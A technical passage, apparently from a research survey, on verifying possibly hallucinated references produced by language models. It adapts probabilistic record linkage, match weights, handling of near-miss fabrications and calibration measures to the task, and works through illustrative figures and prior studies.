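CiteTracer correctly classified 97.55% of 2,450 synthetic references when it read them from bibliography files and 96.07% when it read them from PDFs. It wrongly labelled 3.3% of the real references as hallucinated with bibliography files and 6.8% with PDFs. Of 957 references that conference chairs had judged fabricated, it labelled 929 as hallucinated and put the other 28 in the "potential" class.

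CiteTracer needs specialised instructions to score well on the middle class, "potential". It normally uses a separate language-model judge for each of the three classes. When one general judge replaced all three, F1 on "potential" fell from 95.8 to 20.8.

The codes describe field accuracy in more detail than any of the scores do, but "hallucinated" covers everything from a wrong page number to an invented paper, so an editor has to read the codes to tell which kind of error a reference has.

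### The same error under seven rules

The next table compares the verdicts on A and B with the verdict on a reference whose only error is a year off by one. Where a rule needs a title similarity, the table uses the figures given earlier.

| Checker | Only the year is wrong | Reference A | Reference B |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CiteAudit* | Real, if the year tolerance applies | Fake | Fake |
| Zhao and colleagues | Existing (0.93) | Unresolved (0.82) | Unresolved (0.60 to 0.80) |
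| Neralla and colleagues | Verified (100) | Partial (78) | Likely hallucinated or partial (50 to 65) |
| Aljamaan and colleagues | 1 point of 11 | At least 8 points | At least 4 points |
| Shmatko and Esau | Exists with minor issues | Fake or unsure | Fake |
| Khajavi and colleagues | Minor | Minor | Minor or major |
| Li and colleagues | Hallucinated | Hallucinated | Hallucinated |

A wrong year has no effect under one rule but is enough for another to classify the reference as hallucinated. The designers disagree partly about what they want to measure. But even those who use the same kind of score give the year a weight of either 15% or zero, and neither weight is based on a count of how often years are wrong.

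### What match weights would change

A match weight for the year would come from two such counts. Neralla and colleagues supply a rough version of one. Of the 82 fabricated references that gave a year, 12 had the same year as the closest real paper, which suggests a u-probability of about 0.146. The m-probability can come from Topaz and colleagues' figure of 95.8% for correct years in references to real papers. The weights would be:

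- Year agrees: log2(0.958 ÷ 0.146) = +2.71
- Year disagrees: log2(0.042 ÷ 0.854) = −4.35

By these figures, a wrong year divides the odds of a match by about 20, so a checker that ignores the year discards useful evidence. The exact numbers are unreliable because one count comes from machine-learning papers and the other from biomedical references, and because some of the 100 "fabricated" references describe real works with wrong details. Repeating the calculation with a better sample could correct the weights.

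The same approach gives a reason not to adopt one of Neralla and colleagues' proposed repairs, an "author veto" that would stop a reference from passing if its authors don't match. In their data, fabricated references usually have the wrong authors, but a match weight also depends on how often references to real papers have author errors. Topaz and colleagues found errors in 48.3% of the author lists in such references. Even if every fabricated reference had an incorrect author list, the weight for that error would be only log2(0.483 ÷ 1), or −1.05, which roughly halves the odds that the reference is real. A list with no correct names would be much stronger evidence of fabrication, because the first author is usually right in references to real papers. A veto on any author error would therefore reject many real papers, but a veto only on completely wrong lists might work well.

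Match weights would also reduce the title's influence relative to the other fields. In the illustrative figures used to score A with agreement levels, the title's weight ranges from −5.64 to +9.81, a span of 15.45. The spans for first author, year and venue are 10.88, 8.11 and 5.47. The title therefore accounts for 39% of the total span, first author for 27%, year for 20% and venue for 14%, compared with the weights of 60%, 20%, 15% and 5% that Zhao and colleagues chose.

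Negative weights alone make a difference only when a field is missing. If every field is present, subtracting points for a mismatch has the same effect as adding points for a match and raising the cut-off. A missing field can be given a weight of zero, between the reward for agreement and the penalty for disagreement.

With the same illustrative figures, B's match probability was 0.89. If the verifier couldn't read the authors, only the title's +7.32 would remain, and the probability would rise to 0.994. The missing authors help B here only by removing the evidence against it. Under Neralla and colleagues' rule, B also gains another 21 points for a title that the tool has already counted.

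## Whether the method carries over to references written by language models

The m- and u-probabilities that gave References A and B their scores are illustrative. A working verifier would need real ones. Statisticians also developed the method for records about people, not for references that a language model may have invented. Using it on such references assumes five things:

1. A reference is a record, like those that the method was designed to link.
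2. A database holds nearly every work that a reference could name.
3. Fields are independent once we know whether the reference and the candidate record match.
4. Someone can estimate the m- and u-probabilities, and they stay about the same from one batch of references to the next.
5. A wrong candidate record resembles the reference no more than a random record would.

Decades of work on citation matching support treating a reference as a record, and databases cover most of the literature. The assumptions of independence and stability both fail, but the method can be adjusted for this. The assumption about wrong candidates is the biggest problem, because language models are good at writing made-up references that resemble real ones.

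### Matching references before language models

Computer scientists were matching imperfect references long before chatbots, to build indexes of which papers cite which. *Autonomous citation matching* (Lawrence, Giles and Bollacker, 1999) compared four methods, based on edit distance, shared words, shared words and phrases, and separate fields of the reference. Matching on shared words and phrases made the fewest errors, and matching on fields was the fastest.

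CiteSeer, an early citation index, once listed more than 100 distinct textbooks by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig from around 1995, because people had cited their work in so many ways. *Identity Uncertainty and Citation Matching*, by Pasula, Marthi and colleagues, uses this example to introduce a probability model of errors in references. In the model, each paper has a true title and true authors, and someone citing it may drop, add or change a letter or word, or shorten a first name to an initial. The program learns how often these errors happen, much as EM learns m-probabilities, and looks for likely ways to group the references into papers. On four sets of about 300 to 500 references, it recovered 93% to 97% of the groups perfectly, compared with 79% to 94% for phrase matching.

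Crossref matches references on a much larger scale, and its *What if I told you that bibliographic references can be structured* describes a test on 2,000 references stored as separate fields. The best of three algorithms searches for all the fields together, compares the top results with the reference field by field, and accepts the most similar one if it passes a threshold. It found 95.0% of the correct matches, and 98.3% of the matches it made were correct. Accepting the first search result without comparing fields was much less precise.

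Aria, D'Aniello and Spano (2026), in *A multi-phase reference matching algorithm for bibliometric analysis*, placed their method in the tradition of Fellegi and Sunter, though it groups references by Jaro-Winkler similarity and doesn't calculate match weights. They took 1,064 articles and altered the references to them in 17 ways. F1 was above 0.95 in 15 of these tests and at least 0.78 in the other two. To save time, the algorithm makes fuzzy comparisons only between references with the same first author and year. That shortcut would be risky for model-written references. At that step, the algorithm wouldn't compare Reference A with the correct record because its year is wrong, or Reference B because its authors are invented.

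All this work assumes that whoever wrote a reference had a real work in mind. That is true of corrupted references, which are damaged copies of a real record, but fabricated references have no original, and the older methods were not built to recognise them. Pasula and colleagues assign every reference to some paper, so their model would treat a fabricated reference as a paper that only one person has cited. Crossref allows for references with no match, but only because many works have no Crossref record.

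### What the databases leave out

In *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026), an automatic title search matched 95.1% of 111 million references from four large collections of papers. This gives a sense of how much of the literature a verifier can find.

When few references are fabricated, the remaining 5% can account for most of the unmatched references. In the earlier example, 20 of 1,000 references are fabricated and 980 are valid. If the database lacks 5% of the works that the valid references name, 49 valid references will have no match. Even if all 20 fabricated references also go unmatched, they make up only 29% of the 69 unmatched references.

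*LLM hallucinations in the wild* avoids this by not classifying individual references. It takes the share of references that went unmatched before language models as a baseline and counts only the excess as hallucinated. This is a sensible way to estimate how many references are hallucinated across a whole literature, but an editor can't use it to identify which ones are fabricated.

Other checks have also found real works among apparent fabrications. Eight of the 75 references that Naser's audit had classed as hallucinated turned out to be real. The gaps also vary by subject. In tests by Rao and Callison-Burch, 18.2% of lookups for artificial-intelligence papers found no record, compared with 2.8% for quantum computing. A failed match should therefore count for less in fields with more gaps.

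Database records also contain mistakes. Buchanan, in *Accuracy of Cited References*, examined more than 5,400 cited articles from chemistry journals and found that two citation databases failed to link between 1.2% and 6.9% of them to the right article, partly because of the databases' own transcription errors. Denny and colleagues checked 828 references by hand and found 229 where the published PDF was correct but ACM's metadata was wrong. For example, the metadata had split the surname "Chesñevar" in two. Record linkage can tolerate such mistakes because m-probabilities account for errors in both the reference and the database record. A field accuracy score is less tolerant because it would count the database's mistake as the author's.

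Databases can also contain records of works that don't exist. Tay (2025), in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, discusses a non-existent paper that had 43 citations and an entry in Google Scholar. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* accepts a reference if Google Scholar has a clearly matching record, so it would probably have counted this paper as valid. Pasula and colleagues noticed a related problem in 2002. People copy references from one another, and when several references shared the same unlikely errors, the program classified them as a separate work.

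A verifier can still calculate a match probability, which concerns only the reference and one particular record. The database's coverage matters when someone wants to conclude that a work does not exist because the database has no match for it.

### Errors that come together

Rao and Callison-Burch provide the most detailed evidence on independence. They chose 931 papers from 40 venues in artificial intelligence, medicine, materials science and quantum computing. Some were highly cited, some were rarely cited, and some were too recent for the models to have learned much about them in training. For each paper, they gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash the title and first author and asked for an entry in BibTeX, a format that stores each field of a reference separately. The models searched the web for 97.4% of the entries.

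This produced 2,793 entries. Nine fields of each entry received one of six labels:

| Label | Meaning | Share of applicable fields |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Agrees with the record of some version of the paper | 83.6% |
| Missing | The record has a value but the entry doesn't | 10.1% |
| Partially correct | Overlaps with the right value, such as a shortened author list | 3.5% |
| Fabricated | Has no identifiable source | 1.8% |
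| Substituted | Comes from a different paper or the wrong version | 1.0% |
| Not applicable | The record has no such field | Excluded |

Fixed rules settled 93.6% of the applicable fields, and a language model judged the rest. When a person relabelled 521 of the fields the model had judged, the two agreed on 80.4%. They often disagreed when an entry gave the preprint's DOI and the record gave the published paper's DOI. The model labelled these DOIs substituted, while the person labelled them partially correct.

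The labels are close to agreement levels. "Correct" corresponds to exact agreement and "partially correct" to near agreement, while fabricated and substituted values would both count as different. A match weight doesn't distinguish fabricated from substituted values, but the distinction could help an editor, because a substituted value may mean that the model mixed up two papers.

The errors must have been concentrated in some of the entries, because 50.9% of entries were fully correct, with 83.6% of fields correct overall. If errors in different fields had been independent, only about 18% of entries would have been fully correct. That figure is the product of the accuracies of all nine fields, which ranged from 91.1% for authors to 72.0% for issue numbers. It would be slightly higher for entries with fewer applicable fields, but still far below 50.9%. Claude Sonnet, for example, had about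 the same share of fully correct entries as Gemini (53.0% and 53.6%), although it got only 80.4% of fields right and Gemini got 88.9%.

Rao and Callison-Burch also report how often errors in two fields occurred together. When the year was wrong, the venue was also wrong 87% of the time, compared with about 12% overall. When the venue was wrong, the DOI was also wrong 98% of the time. Title errors were more isolated, and only a third of them came with an author error.

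If errors in year and venue were independent, both would be wrong in about 1.5% of entries. The real figure is about 10%, seven times as high. A verifier that adds the two weights separately would therefore score references to real papers too low by log2(7), or 2.81, when both fields are wrong, even if the fields were independent among non-matching pairs.

The cause of the clustering is less clear. Rao and Callison-Burch attribute much of it to models retrieving the wrong paper. If so, it wouldn't contradict the third assumption, because the method assumes independence only within matches and within non-matches, and an entry copied from the wrong paper is a non-match. But their counts suggest that models rarely retrieved the wrong paper. Of the 1,372 entries with errors, only 14 had three or more substituted fields, while 895 had one or two errors and the other 463 had several errors of mixed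 kinds.

Missing fields probably explain more. They made up 62% of all errors, and an entry that leaves out one field is likely to leave out others. A verifier that gives missing fields zero weight would avoid this part of the problem. Since the co-error figures combine missing and wrong values, they don't show how strongly errors cluster among the values that models gave.

Chen and colleagues looked inside one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, for a common cause of errors in different fields. They trained simple classifiers to predict from the model's internal activity whether a field was wrong. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the classifiers scored 0.81 to 0.92 on the field they were trained for, but only 0.46 to 0.59 on the others. So errors in different fields seem to have different internal signs. They could still occur together, for instance when a paper is so obscure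 that the model has learned nothing about it.

In the BibTeX study, Rao and Callison-Burch also looked up each paper's record and had the models revise their entries to agree with it. The share of fully correct entries rose from 50.9% to 78.3%, and only 0.8% of the fields that had been correct became wrong. A verifier that has found the right record can often repair the reference as well as score it, which may be the best argument for estimating a match probability at all. The test was easier than ordinary checking, though, because the lookups could use the paper's known web address or DOI, while a verifier has to start from whatever the reference says.

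### Error rates that depend on the writer

M-probabilities estimated from human errors are probably wrong for a verifier that checks references written by language models. Denny and colleagues linked 39,620 references from computing-education papers to ACM records and found errors in the author field of 225, or about 0.6%. This is a minimum for human error, since they examined only references whose authors barely overlapped with the record and did not screen for wrong years or venues. A few of the 225 may also come from language models. Still, the rate is far below the 48.3% that Topaz and colleagues found in models' references to real papers.

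If 99% of non-matching pairs have different author lists, a wrong author list gets a weight of log2(0.006 ÷ 0.99), or −7.37, at the human error rate of 0.6%, and log2(0.483 ÷ 0.99), or −1.04, at the model error rate of 48.3%. A verifier tuned on human references would therefore treat an author error in a model-written reference as 80 times stronger evidence against a match than it should.

Nor is there a single rate for models. In the BibTeX study, accuracy depended heavily on how well known the paper was:

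| | Highly cited papers | Rarely cited papers | Recent papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First author correct | 97.3% | 90.4% | 79.8% |
| Title correct | 90.6% | 74.4% | 71.6% |
| Year correct | 98.7% | 88.3% | 67.0% |
| Venue correct | 97.4% | 88.0% | 67.0% |
| Pages correct | 93.2% | 74.9% | 41.4% |
| Match weight for a wrong year | −6.1 | −3.0 | −1.5 |

The last row uses the earlier u-probability of 0.08 for an agreeing year. A wrong year divides the odds of a match by about 71 if the paper is highly cited, but by less than 3 if it is recent. The contrast is somewhat exaggerated because the study counts a missing year as an error.

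The title and first-author figures need more caution because the researchers supplied the title and first author in the prompt. A model that proposes a reference on its own would presumably make more mistakes in these two fields, which count most in a match weight.

Accuracy also varies by model. On recent papers, Gemini got 83.4% of fields right, while GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet got 56.9% and 54.7%. When Chen and colleagues asked nine models for 15 references at a time, without web search, DOI accuracy ranged from 6.4% to 53.5%. One model's titles were correct 57.1% of the time when it wrote five references and 32.5% when it wrote fifteen. The citation style, such as APA or Chicago, hardly mattered. These percentages include fabricated references, so they aren't m-probabilities, but they suggest that estimates from one model and task won't suit another.

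Which papers a model cites also depends on the task. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes an earlier study of 274,000 references that GPT-4o generated for 10,000 papers. Only 40–50% of the references existed, and about 90% of those were to papers among the top 10% most cited in their field. Error rates for highly cited papers are therefore most relevant when a model chooses what to cite, while rates for rarely cited papers are more relevant when a researcher asks it to format a reference to an obscure paper. A verifier usually can't tell which of these tasks produced a reference.

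A verifier can look up the candidate record's citation count. *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (2025) uses citation counts as a stand-in for how often a paper appeared in a model's training data. A verifier could do the same and keep separate m-probabilities for highly cited and rarely cited papers.

It could also rerun EM on each new batch of references, which would make stability less important. But EM needs a lot of data, which a conference with thousands of submissions has and an editor with one manuscript and 40 references lacks.

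### Wrong candidates that look right

In the usual calculation, two records of different things agree only by chance. Two features of reference checking make this unrealistic.

One problem is that a search returns records similar to the reference. The tool that Neralla and colleagues tested makes this worse by keeping only the best match. If each wrong record has a 2% chance of having a title close to the one in the reference, and the search returns ten independent wrong records, the chance that at least one has a close title is 18%.

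The other is that language models build fabricated references from plausible parts. Denny and colleagues found a reference to "Novice Programming Mistakes: A Large-Scale Replication Study", supposedly by Andrew Luxton-Reilly, at a real conference. The paper doesn't exist, but Luxton-Reilly is a real computing education researcher and one of Denny's co-authors on the study that found the reference. A search for the title is likely to return real papers on novice programmers, some perhaps by the same people. Automated audits also find partial matches for fabricated references. Zhao and colleagues say their "unresolved" category includes fabricated references that partly overlap with unrelated records, and eight of the 13 references that İlter confirmed as fabricated had been partial matches.

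To see how much this matters, call a fabricated reference a near-miss if its best candidate record resembles it. Suppose that among near-misses, 10% have a near title and 30% have the same first author as the candidate record. The earlier figures for wrong candidates were 0.05% and 1%. Reference A's score changes as follows, with the other probabilities as before:

| Field | Weight against random records | Weight against near-misses |
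|---|---|---|
| Title (near) | +7.32 | −0.32 |
| First author (agrees) | +6.57 | +1.66 |
| Year (one year apart) | −0.22 | −0.22 |
| Venue (disagrees) | −1.66 | −1.66 |
| Total | +12.01 | −0.54 |
| Match probability, even starting odds | 0.9998 | 0.41 |

Reference A and the Self-Refine record haven't changed, but the near title now counts slightly against a match, because in this example near titles are more common among near-misses (10%) than among references to the right paper (8%). Reference B does even worse, with its match probability dropping from 0.89 to 0.05 without its identifier.

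These new u-probabilities are also illustrative, and they describe an extreme case in which every wrong candidate belongs to a near-miss. In practice there would be a mixture. Some valid references name works that the database lacks, and their best candidates may look much more like random records. Reference A's score depends on the proportions:

| Near-misses among wrong candidates | Total weight | Match probability |
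|---|---|---|
| None | +12.01 | 0.9998 |
| 1% | +6.08 | 0.985 |
| 10% | +2.78 | 0.87 |
| All | −0.54 | 0.41 |

A verifier that treated every wrong candidate as a random record would report 0.9998 in every row. Even if only 1% of wrong candidates were near-misses, its estimated chance of error would be more than 60 times too low. The problem would be worst for lists that a model wrote from memory, where most of the wrong candidates could be near-misses. It would matter less for a typical published paper, whose references are nearly all real.

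### Measuring near-misses

The most direct remedy is to estimate u-probabilities from references that models actually fabricated. This requires confirmed fabrications, each paired with the record that the verifier's own search returns. The set must be large because the relevant agreements are fairly rare. Estimating a u-probability of 0.10 to within two percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 860 fabrications.

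Existing collections of false references are either small or artificial. Denny and colleagues confirmed only 30 hallucinated references. The 2,500 false references in *CiteAudit* are altered real ones, so the closest record to each is usually the original, and the similarity between the two mostly reflects how the researchers altered it. Kim and colleagues' benchmark may be more useful, because part of it consists of references that ChatGPT wrote.

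Confirmed fabrications also tend to be the ones a checker caught, so a sample of them would make near-misses look less convincing than they are. Asking models for references and checking every one by hand would give a better sample.

No published study appears to have estimated m- and u-probabilities on model-written references. The rough year weight calculated earlier from Neralla and colleagues' data shows that such estimates are possible for one field, but a verifier would also need estimates for the other fields and for how the fields vary together.

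### Letting fields depend on each other

Measuring each field separately isn't enough, because near-misses tend to agree on several fields at once. If 1% of wrong candidates are near-misses, a verifier could measure the u-probabilities for title and first author perfectly and still give Reference A a match probability of 0.9991 instead of the correct 0.985, because the two agreements occur together about 16 times as often as the separate u-probabilities imply.

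In *The Estimation of Match Validity under the Fellegi-Sunter Paradigm*, Resnick proposes a correction for this that doesn't need labelled pairs. The method calculates the odds of a pattern of agreement among non-matching pairs as if the fields were independent, then multiplies the odds by an adjuster for each pair of fields that both agree. An algorithm chooses the adjusters, the m- and u-probabilities and the number of matches so that the predicted count of each pattern is as close as possible to the actual count.

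References may have too few fields for this. Four fields that each agree or disagree give 16 patterns, and if we know the total number of pairs, 15 of the counts are free to vary. Resnick's model has 15 unknowns (four m-probabilities, four u-probabilities, six adjusters and the number of matches), which leaves no spare counts to check whether the model fits. The adjusters also apply only to non-matching pairs, while the clustering in the BibTeX study concerns entries that mostly describe the right paper. Covering both would take six more adjusters, for 21 unknowns. More fields or agreement levels would help, as would labelled examples.

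Resnick tested the method on simulated pairs, not on references. In Winkler and Thibaudeau's work with census records, models with interactions fitted the data much better but generally linked records no better. This suggests that the method might do little to improve the choice of record. It could matter more for a verifier's reported probability.

### A separate class for corrupted references

A simpler way to handle clustered errors is to use three classes of references instead of two: accurate references to the candidate work, corrupted references to it, and references to something else. Each class has its own probabilities of agreement, and fields are independent within each class.

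A model with two classes of references, accurate and corrupted, can reproduce the clustering of errors in the BibTeX study. Suppose that 88% of references to the right paper are accurate, with a 1% chance of error in each field, and the other 12% are corrupted, with a 94% chance of error in each field. The year is then wrong in about 12% of references, and the venue is also wrong in 87% of those. Both figures are close to the real ones, even though the model treats errors as independent within each class.

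The result would also be more useful to an editor. A verifier could report, for example, a 5% chance that a reference is accurate, an 85% chance that it is a corrupted reference to a particular paper, and a 10% chance that it describes something else. An ordinary match probability would combine the first two into 0.90, which wouldn't show that the reference probably contains errors.

The classes are hard to define. One of the hallucinated references that Denny and colleagues confirmed gave the correct title, venue and DOI of a paper on AI code generation but named three prominent researchers who didn't write it. Because it identifies a real work, it would belong with the corrupted references here. EM won't settle how to classify such references, because the groups it finds may not be the ones an editor cares about. With four fields, it would also have to estimate 14 unknowns from 15 counts,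 and having more counts than unknowns doesn't guarantee a unique answer.

The three labels that Khajavi and colleagues use are similar, but their system doesn't estimate the probability of each. Their benchmark could provide starting values for EM, although its deliberately introduced errors may not be typical.

### Allowing for no match

The ordinary model can give two different papers a match probability of 0.9 each. Sadinle avoids this by giving each record a single label, which is either its match in the other file or "no match". The probabilities of a record's possible labels add up to 1.

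For example, suppose a search returns two papers, and the result of comparing the reference with each paper is nine times as likely if that paper is the right one as if it isn't. Scored separately with even starting odds, each paper would get a probability of 0.9. If we instead give equal starting chances to the first paper, the second paper and neither, the probabilities are in the ratio 9 to 9 to 1, so each paper gets 0.47 and the chance that neither is right is 0.05. An editor would learn that the reference probably describes a real paper but that the verifier can't identify which one.

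This needs a starting probability for "no match", which depends on both the base rate of fabrication and the coverage of the database. A "no match" result can still mean either that the work doesn't exist or that the database lacks it. Distinguishing the two requires an estimate of how well the database covers the subject and period. The fields of the reference may not help much, since an invented paper and an unindexed one can look equally plausible.

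Sadinle applied the method to records of people killed in El Salvador's civil war, where it is reasonable to assume that each person appears at most once in each file. Bibliographic databases often violate this assumption. Of the 997 papers that Rao and Callison-Burch first sampled, 134 had both a published version and an arXiv preprint, and in quantum computing the share was 45%. If the two versions have separate records, the method could split a correct reference's probability between them and make the reference look uncertain. A verifier would have to group the versions of each work before deciding which work, if any, the reference describes.

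## Calibration: when a score can be read as a probability

Reference A's match probability was 0.33, 0.9998 or 0.41, depending on how the calculation treated near agreement and wrong candidates. Checking A alone can't show which figure is right, because A either describes the Self-Refine paper or it doesn't. But a verifier scores many references, so a person can count how many of the pairs with a given score are matches. The scores are calibrated if these proportions equal the scores, so that, for example, 80% of the pairs with a match probability of 0.8 are matches.

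This test doesn't apply to measures of closeness, such as the 0.89 for A's title, because they predict nothing.

### Two measures on ten pairs

Suppose a verifier estimates the probability of a match for each of ten pairs of a reference and a candidate record, and a person then checks every pair.

| Score | Pairs | Matches | Share that match | Gap | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
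| 0.9 | 5 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| 0.6 | 3 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.88 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the pairs into bins by score. For each bin, it takes the gap between the average score and the share that match, and then it averages the gaps, weighting each by its number of pairs:

ECE = 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.27 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.15

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome, which is 1 for a match and 0 for a non-match. A match scored 0.9 adds 0.01, while a non-match scored 0.9 adds 0.81. The squared differences for the ten pairs add up to 1.75, so the Brier score is 0.175. Lower is better for both measures.

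ECE depends on the choice of bins, because scores that are too high can cancel out scores that are too low in the same bin. It also exaggerates the error in small samples. If five pairs are scored 0.9, the closest possible match rates are 80% and 100%, so even a perfectly calibrated verifier would show a gap of at least 0.10. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which tests how well language models judge their own answers, uses the Brier score as its main measure. The Brier score needs no bins, and a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its true belief.

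### Calibrated but useless

Half of the ten pairs match, so a verifier that scored every pair 0.5 would have an ECE of zero, but its scores would not help an editor decide which references to check. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) makes the same point about a language model that always states its overall accuracy as its confidence.

This constant guess has a Brier score of 0.25, worse than the original verifier's 0.175, because the Brier score also rewards telling matches from non-matches. AUROC measures that ability separately, as the chance that a randomly chosen match scores higher than a randomly chosen non-match, with ties counting as half. The AUROC is 0.84 for the original verifier and 0.5 for the constant guess.

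A verifier can also rank well but be poorly calibrated. One that gave every match 0.02 and every non-match 0.01 would rank the pairs perfectly, but its scores could not be read as probabilities. Ranking is enough for an editor who has time to check 20 references and wants to start with those most likely to be wrong. The editor needs calibrated scores to estimate how many errors remain among the others.

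### Counting the same evidence twice

When fields depend on each other, a verifier counts some evidence twice, which tends to make match probabilities too extreme. If the starting odds are even, evidence with a weight of +4 gives odds of 16 to 1, or a probability of 0.94. Counting it twice gives a weight of +8, odds of 256 to 1 and a probability of 0.996. For evidence against a match, a weight of −4 gives a probability of 0.06, and counting it twice gives a weight of −8 and a probability of 0.004.

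The difference between 0.94 and 0.996 matters a lot when counting errors. *Decision Rules and Error-Rate Estimation for Record Linkage Using a Probability Model* (Block, 2018) proposes estimating the number of false links by adding up the probability that each accepted pair is not a match. For 1,000 pairs at 0.996, this gives about 4 false links. If the true probability is 0.94, there are about 59.

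The Brier score would average 0.058 instead of 0.055, a difference that would hardly reveal that the verifier had underestimated its errors by a factor of 15. Anyone testing a verifier should therefore also compare the predicted and actual number of errors among the highest scores.

Scoring each pair separately can also cause miscalibration. *Scaling Bayesian Probabilistic Record Linkage with Post-Hoc Blocking* (2019) reports that fastLink's match probabilities often sum to more than one for this reason.

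### Whether modelling the dependence helps

The example assumes that the verifier uses the correct m- and u-probabilities. If it estimates them from unlabelled pairs, dependence can distort the estimates too, and the scores may then be too high or too low.

In *Incorporating Conditional Dependence in Latent Class Models for Probabilistic Record Linkage*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2019) linked patient records from two hospitals in Indiana. They took pairs with the same social security number and compared them on postcode, telephone number, middle initial, surname and sex. Manual review of a sample showed that 97% of the pairs were matches, but the standard model, which assumes independence, estimated 44%. In this kind of model, the estimated share of matches equals the average match probability, so the scores were too low by about 0.53 on average. A likely reason is that people who move change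 their postcode and telephone number together, and the model classified many of their pairs as non-matches.

Two models that allowed for dependence between pairs of fields estimated 95% and 93%, and AUROC rose from about 0.85 to 0.90. More flexible versions of these two models fitted the data even better but gave worse estimates, 72% and 78%, so a good fit does not guarantee calibration.

The correction made no difference in a second test with more informative fields, such as date of birth and social security number. Every model correctly estimated that about 6% of the pairs matched, and every AUROC was above 0.99.

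In simulations, Xu and colleagues found that the standard model did worst when nearly all or nearly none of the pairs matched and the dependence was in the larger group. The references in a typical published paper fit this description, because nearly all are real and errors in references to real papers cluster. However, titles are highly informative, which should reduce the problem. In the same simulations, a model with the wrong kind of dependence could rank pairs worse than one with no dependence.

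Other evidence is weaker. In *A practical approach for incorporating dependence among fields in probabilistic record linkage*, Daggy, Xu and colleagues (2013) looked for duplicates in a county health department's records. Allowing for the dependence between telephone number and postcode reduced the number of declared matches from 1,152 to 1,082. A drop would be expected if the standard model had counted some evidence twice, but nobody checked whether the 70 extra matches were wrong.

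On simulated pairs, Resnick's adjusters for pairs of fields raised the R² between predicted and actual match rates from 0.968 to 0.974. R² measures how close the points are to a fitted line, so it can be high even if every prediction is too high by the same amount.

### Belin and Rubin's method

Belin and Rubin (1995), in *A Method for Calibrating False-Match Rates in Record Linkage*, left the match weights unchanged and estimated how many false matches lie above each possible cut-off.

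Their method treats the observed weights as a mixture of two groups, one from true matches and one from false matches. A mathematical transformation makes the distribution of weights in each group roughly bell-shaped. The EM algorithm then estimates the centre and spread of each group and the share of pairs in it. For any cut-off:

false match rate = λF ÷ (λF + (1 − λ)T)

Here λ is the share of all pairs that are false matches, F is the share of false matches with weights above the cut-off, and T is the share of true matches with weights above it. For example, if 10% of the pairs are false matches, and 5% of those and 90% of the true matches have weights above the cut-off, the false match rate is 0.005 ÷ (0.005 + 0.81), or about 0.6%.

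This method tolerates double counting because it doesn't treat a weight of +8 as odds of 256 to 1. It only requires that true matches generally have higher weights than false ones, and that the weights in each group have roughly the expected distribution. Belin and Rubin report that it performed well on census data. In simulations where its assumptions did not hold, it slightly overstated the false match rate on average.

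A later test at the US Census Bureau went badly. Layne, Wagner and Rothhaas (2014), in *Estimating Record Linkage False Match Rate for the Person Identification Validation System*, started with records whose identity the Bureau had already confirmed by social security number. They removed the numbers, linked the records again by other fields, and compared the method's estimates with the actual errors. Three of the results were:

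| Records | Search | Estimated false match rate | Actual false match rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare | By address | 2.22% | 0.004% |
| Indian Health Service | By name | 0.27% | 0.71% |
| Commercial data | By date of birth | 1.67% | 6.60% |

The estimate was too high in five of the eleven comparisons and too low in the other six. Layne and colleagues attribute these errors to the shape of the data. Most true matches agreed on nearly everything and had almost the same weight, so the distribution of weights had tall spikes that no transformation could turn into a bell shape.

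A reference verifier would probably have the same problem. Four fields that each agree or disagree can produce only 16 different totals, and most references to real papers would score at or near the highest.

The method also needs some labelled pairs to choose the transformation, which may be unavoidable. In *Automatically Estimating Record Linkage False Match Rates*, Winkler offers an alternative for cases where most true matches are well separated from other pairs, but argues that estimating error rates without labelled data is probably impossible in general.

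### Recalibrating on a labelled sample

If someone has to label pairs anyway, a simpler remedy is to learn a correction from them. Platt scaling adjusts the total weight, including the starting odds, with two numbers:

new weight = a × old weight + b

The values of a and b are chosen so that the resulting probabilities fit the labelled pairs as well as possible. A value of a below 1 makes all the scores less extreme, while b moves them all up or down. If a verifier has counted all its evidence twice, a = 0.5 corrects this exactly, turning a score of +8 (probability 0.996) back into +4 (probability 0.94). A variant called temperature scaling adjusts only a.

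Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher old score can't lead to a lower new one. It replaces each score with the share of labelled pairs at that score that match, and merges neighbouring groups when the higher-scoring group has the lower share. In the ten-pair example, 0.9 would become 0.80, 0.6 would become 0.33 and 0.1 would become 0. On those ten pairs, ECE would fall from 0.15 to zero and the Brier score from 0.175 to 0.147.

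This result is too optimistic, because the correction was tested on the same pairs used to fit it. The new score of 0 means that a match is impossible, but only two pairs support this. Because isotonic regression can set a score from so few pairs, it needs many more labels than Platt scaling, and both methods need to be tested on new pairs.

Neither method improves the ranking much, if at all. Platt scaling with a positive a leaves the order unchanged, and isotonic regression can only create ties. If a fabricated reference scores higher than a real one, recalibration won't put them in the right order.

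The correction also depends on the base rate. Suppose it is fitted on pairs where half match, then applied to a published paper's references, where 98% match. The starting odds of a match rise from even to 49 to 1, so a pair with a score of 0.80 should get 0.995. Adding log2(49), or 5.61, to b makes this adjustment, but it requires knowing the new base rate.

Recalibration can also make calibration worse. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (Abbasli, Wang and Toyoda, 2026) applied Platt scaling to the probabilities that language models assigned to their own answers to trivia questions. Expected calibration error fell from 0.046 to 0.013 for Llama 3.1 and from 0.044 to 0.010 for Mistral, but rose from 0.090 to 0.232 for GPT-4o.

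### Asking a language model how sure it is

Instead of using match weights, a verifier could ask a language model for the probability that a reference or claim is correct. Recent studies suggest that these stated probabilities are informative but usually too high.

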